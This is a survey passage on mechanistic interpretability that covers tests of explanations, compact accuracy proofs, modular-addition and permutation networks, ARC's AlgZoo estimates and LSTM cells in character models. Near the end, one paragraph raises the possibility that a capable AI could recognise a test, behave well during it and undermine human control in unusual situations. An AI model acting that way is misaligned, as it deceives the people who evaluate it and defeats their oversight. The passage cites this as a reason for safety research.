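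The first row shows how a wrong explanation can pass. The explanation leaves out the check on the first bracket, but you couldn't tell that from its score of 88%. Strings with equal totals usually pass the fuller check too, so most swaps do no harm.

The third head's score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split its input into pieces and drew each piece from a different string, even though this made the explanation's claims more specific. They concluded that the gain was spurious, because mixing the pieces had diluted signs of imbalance that their explanation had overlooked. One remedy is to let an opponent choose the most damaging of the allowed swaps, much as later work does with adversarial ablation.

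*Failure by Interference*, a study of larger language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, reports that many components make their own predictions about closing brackets, some reliably and some not. An account with two neat checks probably wouldn't fit these models.

### Replacing the network with a program

A researcher who understands a network's mechanism should be able to write it as a program and run that program in the network's place. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set out criteria such a program should meet. Their two-layer network reads ten conditions of the form "A or B" on five true-or-false variables and decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether any setting of the variables meets all ten. They report that the first layer reads the conditions and the rest of the network tries possible settings, of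 which there are only 32.

They match each step of the program to a stage of the network, with one function that translates activations into symbols and another that translates symbols back. Then they check each step in two ways:

- Give the step the network's real activations, translated into symbols, and compare its result with the network's.
- Run the program from the beginning, so that the step receives whatever the earlier steps produced, and compare again.

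In both cases they also translate the result back into activations, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output changes. An explanation passes if disagreements are rare enough on a sample of inputs.

Running the program from the beginning is a much harder test than checking each step separately. If, hypothetically, each of five steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, every step looks fine on its own, but the whole program could be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues argue that the best-known explanation of a toy network, Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of modular addition, had support only from tests of single steps.

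A bad explanation can still pass if the program is allowed to be unreadable. Palumbo and colleagues couldn't derive the rule for the network's second layer from attention patterns, so they fitted decision trees automatically, and a large enough tree can imitate almost anything. They leave it to people who know the task to judge what counts as readable.

### Proving a bound on accuracy

The strictest test turns the explanation into a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use what they know about a network to calculate, from its weights, an accuracy it is certain to reach. The calculation has to be shorter than trying every input. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee, often to 0%, but can't make it false, because the proof counts every input it can't settle as an error.

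The networks read k whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. The researchers trained 151 networks for k = 4, which differed only in their random seed and reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. They trained another 604 for k = 5, 10 and 20.

Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention the head gives it by about 3.4, so 45 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

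Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. These are some of the results for k = 4, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as the worst of them | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
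| The same, without a trick for related errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies. If the network is right on every simplified input made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it must also be right on the full input. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, and the proof is about four million times shorter than trying every full input.

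The third strategy does not need to check all of those. The last number in the list hardly affects where the head attends, and numbers well below the maximum get almost no attention, so the proof can handle them as a group. Better understanding gives shorter proofs because each regularity a researcher knows about removes cases that would otherwise need separate checks. The reduction in computation grows quickly with k. For k = 20, trying every input would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the second strategy guarantees 88.4% in under two minutes.

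But shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, because they simplify the network and then have to allow for the worst case in whatever the simplifications miss. Networks that fit the explanation more closely got tighter guarantees from proofs of the same length, although the relationship was loose (R² = 0.41 for the clearest case). Comparing different proof strategies can make it seem that understanding weakens the guarantees, because the strategies that use the most understanding also have the shortest proofs and the weakest guarantees.

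### How small errors add up

A proof can lose much of its guarantee by taking the worst case of each part of a network separately, and the trick in the table reduces that loss. Suppose two parts both affect the score of the right answer, and both depend on a number y that is either 0 or 10. One part adds y and the other adds 10 − y, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes each part's worst case separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Moving everything that depends on y into the same calculation gives the correct total of 10. Gross and colleagues' version of this rearrangement raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, and they knew where to apply it because they knew which quantities varied together.

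Often nobody knows why the errors from simplifying a network's parts don't build up. The table of attention scores in these networks is the product of four matrices, and replacing the table with its single strongest pattern reduces accuracy very little. Replacing each of the four matrices in this way, and assuming that the errors combine as badly as possible, gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors don't build up. Partly for this reason, mechanistic estimates, which belong with the work on algorithmic tasks, aim for a good guess instead of a guarantee.

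Experiments on another kind of network still make a strong case for proofs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two explanations, both based on true observations about the neurons. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, the highest accuracy it could guarantee was 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input.

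Wu and colleagues' account also gave 0% for about half of the networks. When they looked inside, many of these networks turned out to work differently from the account, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding. Swapping experiments were much worse at detecting wrong explanations. They supported the earlier explanation even on a network where Wu and colleagues knew it couldn't be right. A failed proof isn't conclusive either, since someone may have turned a good explanation into a clumsy proof.

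### Attempts on language models

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. The method starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and δₗ is the new error it introduces. With invented values of K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers.

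On a TinyStories model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from multiple features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activity, so the error could be reduced.

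*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with larger models, including a Llama model with three billion weights. It replaces a model's blocks with simplified stand-ins and provides a computer-checkable bound on each stand-in's error. This establishes that a stand-in is close to the original, but people still have to understand the stand-in. No published method yet comes near proving a useful bound for a whole language model from an explanation that a person can follow.

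### Does a lookup table count as an explanation?

Testing a network on every input proves what it does without explaining how it does it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this objection to earlier accounts of networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Those accounts described the MLP layer by listing its output for every possible pair of inputs, which only copies its behaviour. Yip and colleagues found a formula for the layer instead. However, a good formula can still lead to a loose proof. Their proof guarantees a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the part of the calculation, while the actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05.

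By this standard, an explanation as long as the weights achieves nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The standard is hard to meet even for the largest-of-k networks. Gross and colleagues count how many numbers each proof strategy must take unchanged from the network. The shortest proofs need roughly 4,000 to 8,000, and the network has only 8,320 weights. Much of what remains uncompressed is the table that governs copying, which Gross and colleagues couldn't compress even though they knew what it did.

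Length alone can't be the standard for explaining a text model. A grid of current and next symbols fully explains a network with no attention or MLP layers. For enwik8, with vectors of 64 numbers, that network has 26,240 weights and the grid has 205 × 205 = 42,025 entries. The explanation is longer than the weights but still good, because every entry has a plain meaning, which no single weight has.

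A table of facts has a similar defence, since a full account has to list pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". But a table of whole contexts, with predictions for each of the about 10²³ possible strings of ten bytes, would only repeat what the network does. A reasonable standard is to accept a table if each entry makes sense alone, applies in many contexts, and records something arbitrary in the text. The explanation must also include the rules for when the network uses an entry.

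The compression contests suggest a way to stop such tables from growing without limit: add the explanation's own length to the size of the compressed file. Surprise accounting, a method from the work on algorithmic tasks, uses a similar idea. In the invented example above, suppose the model has a million four-byte weights. The weights and the compressed file take up 4 + 16.25 = 20.25 MB. The explanation compresses the file to 18.75 MB, so its total is smaller only if the explanation is shorter than 1.5 MB. This limit depends on the amount of text. On enwik9, which is ten times as long, the missing 0.2 bits per character would add 25 MB to the compressed file. That is more than the 4 MB the weights take up, so no explanation with that gap could have a smaller total, however short it was.

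## Working out networks trained on small algorithmic tasks

Networks that learn an exact rule are the most likely to have a short explanation. The most studied rule is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113. The sizes they give imply that it had about 226,000 weights. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they used 30% of them for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. It solved nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers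 don't help with unseen sums, so the network must have learned a method.

### Adding on a circle

The method places the numbers around a circle. With modulus P, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is the frequency. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

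cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last step is an ordinary matrix multiplication.

Take 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the one before. So 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2. These are the scores for every possible answer, at this frequency and two others:

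| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 at frequency 1, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

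### How good is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies. Only six were strong in the network's table of number vectors, and the later layers used five of those six.

The output end of the network also fits this account. The matrix that turns neuron activity into answer scores depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP layer's activity.

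They then replaced or removed parts of the network:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas using one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The losses in the middle rows are all practically zero, so the improvements there are much weaker evidence than the last row. One weakness is that the formulas for the neurons were fitted to their recorded activity rather than derived from the weights.

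The explanation also helped show why the improvement came so late. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen sums dropped only at that point. Judged by accuracy alone, the method would have seemed to appear suddenly.

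### The clock and the pizza

A circle in the number vectors doesn't prove that the network adds angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers using a modulus of 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to be equal everywhere. Ordinary attention can compute the products that the trigonometric identities need, because a head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight that depends on the input. With fixed attention, the layer can only average the two number vectors, so the network needs another way to find the answer.

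The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point is in the direction of half the required angle, or exactly opposite when the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right direction in both cases. The neurons can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons that set negative values to zero can together compute an absolute value. The score for answer c becomes

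|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the network has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in, and they call the earlier one the clock. With a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, the pizza algorithm scores the right answer to 4 + 5 at 0.90 but the right answer to 3 + 6 at only 0.22. The clock scores both at 1. On a 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre and the sums can't be recovered from them. Other frequencies make up for this. At frequency 2, the right answer to 3 + 6 scores 0.90.

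Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and compared the resulting scores with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Using one circle alone, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and using the three main circles together, it got 91.4%. They also trained networks whose attention ranged between fixed and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza method to the clock method as attention became stronger.

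A less famous result in the same paper suggests that one explanation may not cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, which varied in width and attention strength, had number vectors that formed circles by a strict measure. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

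The clock and pizza algorithms may still have something in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, neurons with frequency 15 repeat about every 3.93 numbers (59/15), so they roughly record the remainder after dividing by 4. Several such rough remainders together identify the answer. This is a reasonable description of what the networks have in common, but it is more abstract than either algorithm and doesn't replace the step-by-step account.

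Whether researchers see a simple pattern in the weights can also depend on how they order the numbers. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found solutions that used every frequency and seemed to have no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network uses only a few frequencies when the numbers are put in an order that turns multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 5.

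### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two. A harder example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters, and there are 14,400 possible ordered pairs to combine. Researchers have given rival explanations of how networks that learn this task work.

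In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each rearrangement, and that multiplying these matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case. To score an answer, the network multiplies the product of the input matrices by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal.

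In the standard representation of S₅, that sum is the number of objects that the true result and the proposed answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and a wrong one scores at most 2, because two different rearrangements of five objects agree on at most three of them.

The vectors in Chughtai and colleagues' network spanned only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions. Sixteen belonged to the standard representation and one to a representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even. The formulas for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. But networks trained from other random seeds learned different representations, so a detailed account of one network doesn't carry over to the next.

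*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains the same kind of network in terms of sets of rearrangements, such as the 24 that send object 1 to place 3. Each neuron stays off if the correct answer is in its set, and otherwise tends to lower the score of every answer in the set.

Wu and colleagues, whose proofs could not confirm this second account, objected that the first one left out how the neurons multiply matrices, and that the second left too many of the weights undetermined. Their own explanation has neither gap. For the standard representation, it works like this. Suppose rearrangement y happens first and x second, so each object goes to a middle place and then to a final one. The network assigns a fixed number n to each of the five middle places. For every object j and final place i, it has a neuron that computes

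ReLU( n(the middle place that x sends to i) − n(the middle place that y sends j to) )

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the two rearrangements together take j to i, both terms refer to the same middle place, and the neuron is off. If they don't, the neuron may be on, and it then lowers the score of every answer that takes j to i.

The right answer therefore never loses points. A wrong answer takes the five objects to five places. The differences for its five neurons add up to zero, because each middle place appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the five numbers are all different, these differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

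So 25 neurons are enough, and a paragraph is enough to explain why they work. The explanation also accounts for why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same dimension, which would need 100 neurons. In many of the networks that the proofs didn't cover, the neurons don't all use the same five numbers, or some of the 25 pairs are missing. Wu and colleagues found neither problem in 55 of their 100 networks, and for those the proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7%.

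A stronger test is to predict part of a network's structure before training it. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used only the table of answers to calculate which directions a network trained on S₅ should end up using. They found two equally good sets of 16 directions out of 120. Ordinary networks ended with a median of 90.5% of their vectors' squared size in one of these sets. Confining networks to such a set from the start cut the median time to learn the rule from 64,050 steps to 150. When networks could use only the direction that separates odd from even permutations, none got more than one question in 60 right, which was the limit the researchers had calculated. This is very good evidence about where the network stores its information, but it doesn't show what each neuron does with it.

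These networks don't seem to learn everything a mathematician knows about groups. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that networks trained on modular addition treat a + b and b + a alike, but none that any network treats the identity, the element that changes nothing, as special. Networks could not reliably combine the identity with an element they had never seen. That fits the matrix account, in which a network has no useful matrix for an element absent from its training.

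### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on ways to check AI systems without relying only on test runs, has shown that networks much smaller than a modular addition network with 226,000 weights can be harder to explain. *ARC's AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied seriously has 432, and they failed to explain it fully. The modular addition network is probably easier partly because modular addition has an exact symmetry, which gives all the network's parts the same regular form.

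ARC judges an explanation by the mechanistic estimate it leads to, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy (or loss) deduced from the weights without running the network on sample inputs. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude, such as "10%" for a network that chooses among ten answers. Unlike the guarantees of Gross and colleagues, it doesn't have to be a lower limit. By January 2024, ARC was working on such estimates for networks that output the largest of several numbers. Gabriel Wu (2024) set out the problem that month in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*.

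The obvious alternative to a mechanistic estimate is to run the network on random inputs and count how often it is right. With N samples and a true accuracy p, the average squared error of sampling is p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so 1,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimate that uses three million should be at least as accurate as 1,000 samples. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights many times and averages the squared error over the altered networks.

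ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method, if given suitable advice, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states a broader conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any other method if it has a record of how training arrived at the weights.

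ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. It adds two amounts, both in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how unlikely it was that all the checks would come out as they did. This is calculated in the same way as code lengths in compression, so a match with a 1 in 2,048 probability of happening by chance adds 11 bits. The second is how surprising the network's accuracy still is, given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights.

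### Ten parameters and 40 bits

The 10- and 432-parameter networks belong to a family that has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks with no bias terms:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU( W hₜ + v xₜ )

where xₜ is the current number and the state h starts at zero. After the last number, another matrix turns the state into a score for each position. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution.

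The smallest reads two numbers and has two neurons, so it only has to find the smaller number. ARC gives weights that do this perfectly:

- The input weights are +1 and −1.
- Each neuron has a weight of −1 from itself and +1 from the other.
- The score for the first position is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the score for the second is the reverse.

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the state is (3, 0) after the first number. After the second number, it is ReLU(−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the state ends as (0, 2), and the network picks the second position.

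The trained network is nearly the same but not exact. The neurons' on/off states divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two wedges contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there the coefficients have to match almost exactly. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate. Estimating an error this rare by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

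ARC's surprise for this explanation comes to:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is bigger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹, in two wedges | 22 |
| Accuracy still unexplained | about 0 |
| **Total** | **40** |

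The ten weights take up 320 bits when stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. ARC thinks training plausibly needed 40 bits of optimisation, because it had to make the coefficients match, but ARC didn't measure that number independently.

The explanation mostly works by checking every wedge, which is impractical for longer lists because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's 32 parameters to avoid checking similar regions separately. The estimates roughly match those from sampling using the same amount of computation, but ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding. The analysis still let the researchers write better weights by hand, which are 99.99% accurate.

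### The network with 432 parameters

The third network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so checking regions one by one is infeasible. ARC's researchers instead looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. After rounding the weights, they follow these rules, where x is the new input and the values on the right are from the step before:

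n₂ ← ReLU( n₂ + n₄ )

n₄ ← ReLU( x − n₂ − n₄ )

If neurons 2 and 4 previously summed to s and the newest input is x, their new sum is s + ReLU(x − s), which is the larger of x and s. So their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the newest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest input exceeds it.

Three more neurons use this running maximum:

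n₇ ← ReLU( n₂ + n₄ − x )

n₆ ← ReLU( n₂ − x )

n₁ ← ReLU( n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x )

Neuron 7 gives the distance from the newest input up to the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-newest input, because n₂ was already one step out of date. Neuron 1 leaves out the third-newest input instead, because the difference n₆ − n₇ changes the old maximum into the maximum without the input that was then second-newest and is now third-newest.

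Here are the five neurons for the inputs 1, 4, 2 and 3:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Running maximum | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 1 above the newest input. Neuron 1 shows that this gap disappears when the third-newest input is left out. Leaving out any other input would not have changed the maximum, so the third-newest input is the maximum and the newest is second-largest.

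ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons, which computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% right. But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons are connected to many others, so they can't be picked out in small groups. The derivation above also relies on rounded weights, and ARC hasn't explained how the rounding errors affect the more complicated neurons. As a result, the explanation doesn't give an adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy.

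### Attempts since January 2026

ARC's challenge is to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling. Readers soon started on it, and one showed that a formula using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared closely fits the signals reaching four neurons (R² = 0.992). That reader didn't examine most of the other neurons or explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

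Martin Keane got further. Almost every ablation badly hurt the network's accuracy, so it seems none of the neurons can be ignored. But when Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step for given positions of the two largest numbers. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are matrix multiplications that combine into a single matrix, which makes the two-number case much easier to study.

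However, the result also suggests that the network's errors, which occur in nearly 5% of cases, come from the other eight numbers, and an accuracy estimate has to get those errors right. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge, either by hand or with AI agents. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted and called matching sampling a "practical intermediate target".

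ARC has meanwhile turned to untrained networks with random weights. It hopes to solve these first and then adapt the method to each step of training. The method in the 2026 paper on wide random networks beat sampling, but ARC says it breaks down as networks get deeper. ARC has therefore opened a contest to improve the method, with a later prize pool of at least $100,000. Entrants may use language models without limit.

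In *predicting a network without running*, contestant jamesrahenry gives an account of the contest's first phase that is not encouraging for purely mechanistic methods. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and carefully chosen samples did better than formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come only about fifth. In nearly every late write-up, language-model agents ran most of the experiments. These results are unofficial and don't refute ARC's conjecture, which only requires that some good method exists. But they show that sampling can still be hard to beat when there is no trained structure to explain.

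Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offer easier practice, in which the solver works out the algorithm a network has learned instead of estimating its accuracy. By the summer of 2026 the lab had listed two puzzles, one with a network that counts the different symbols in a list of ten and one with a network that finds the largest number in a list. Each comes with trained weights and a starter notebook, and the lab planned to resume its monthly releases in September.

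### Is an accuracy estimate an explanation?

Most people who want to understand a network want to know how it reaches an answer. An accuracy estimate is just one number, and a method could produce it with a long calculation that nobody can follow. Working through the rules for neurons 2 and 4 explains how the network keeps a running maximum, but under ARC's standard, this counts only once it improves an estimate.

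ARC largely accepts the objection. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and says it cares more about uses such as estimating the probability of rare events than about understanding for its own sake. Its example in the contest announcement is whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave well, so running it on many inputs may not give a reliable answer. A calculation from the weights could help even if no person could follow all of it.

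That is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but they are not the same as understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside a separate prize for methods that improve understanding, and say ARC is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code", however well it scores. Surprise accounting deals with part of the problem, because it counts every lucky check in an explanation against it, but an explanation can be short in bits and still be hard for a person to follow.

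The estimates are most useful for testing whether an explanation is complete. Failing to produce an estimate shows a researcher how much is left to explain, even when labeling five neurons correctly has made the work seem nearly done. Using the same test on a small compression model would be harder, because Wikipedia's text, unlike AlgZoo's inputs, doesn't follow a simple formula. To estimate the model's bits per character without running it on text, a researcher would first need a description of the text, such as counts of short sequences. Any error in that description would carry over into the estimate.

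## Reading the units of character-level models

Because researchers have no known rule to look for in a character model, most have started by watching individual units while the network processes text, looking for a pattern that a person can name.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, called character models an "interpretable testbed" for this kind of work. They avoided enwik8 because it mixes ordinary language with markup. Instead they used *War and Peace*, 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, 6.2 million characters full of brackets, indentation and comments. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The networks had one to three layers and between about 50,000 and 1.3 million weights.

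### Cells that track quotes, brackets and lines

Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text according to the value of a single LSTM cell and looked for cells whose colours followed a recognisable pattern. One cell started each line at a high value and fell steadily until the line break, so its value gave the position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. Researchers have since studied line-length tracking in a large language model.

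An LSTM's gates make this kind of memory easy to build, because they can store a 1 in the cell at an opening bracket, hold it, and clear it at the closing bracket. Quotation marks are harder if the same character opens and closes a quotation, because the gates must then set or clear the cell depending on its current value.

The quote cell held its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell formed on shorter quotations and then also worked on longer ones. To keep half its value for 230 characters, a cell needs a forget gate (the f in the LSTM's update rule) that averages about 0.997. Karpathy and colleagues found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, but that threshold is too low to show how many cells can hold a value this long, because a gate at exactly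 0.9 loses 88% of the cell's value in 20 characters.

The paper gives no figure for the share of cells a person could read. In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated the share at about 5%, or about 26 cells in a 512-cell network. He based the estimate on looking at pictures, without a stated criterion, so someone else might have counted half or twice as many.

The same post shows four units from an LSTM trained on enwik8:

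- One is active inside web addresses and inactive elsewhere.
- One is active inside the double square brackets of a link. It switches on only after the second bracket, so something else in the network probably records that one bracket has appeared.
- One changes steadily from the beginning of a link to its end.
- One drops sharply after the first "w" of "www".

Karpathy called such conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the network's state is large and spread over many units. A more basic problem is that neither the post nor the paper reports an ablation of these cells, so the pictures show what the cells' activity correlates with but not what the network uses the cells for.

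### Where the network beats counting

Karpathy and colleagues also compared their networks with n-gram models, which only count short sequences of characters. These are the losses on held-out text, in bits per character:

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Counts using the last character | 3.46 | 3.90 |
| Counts using the last 3 | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| Counts using the last 5 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
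| Counts using the last 9 | 1.72 | 1.35 |
| Counts using the last 20 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Best LSTM | 1.56 | 1.21 |

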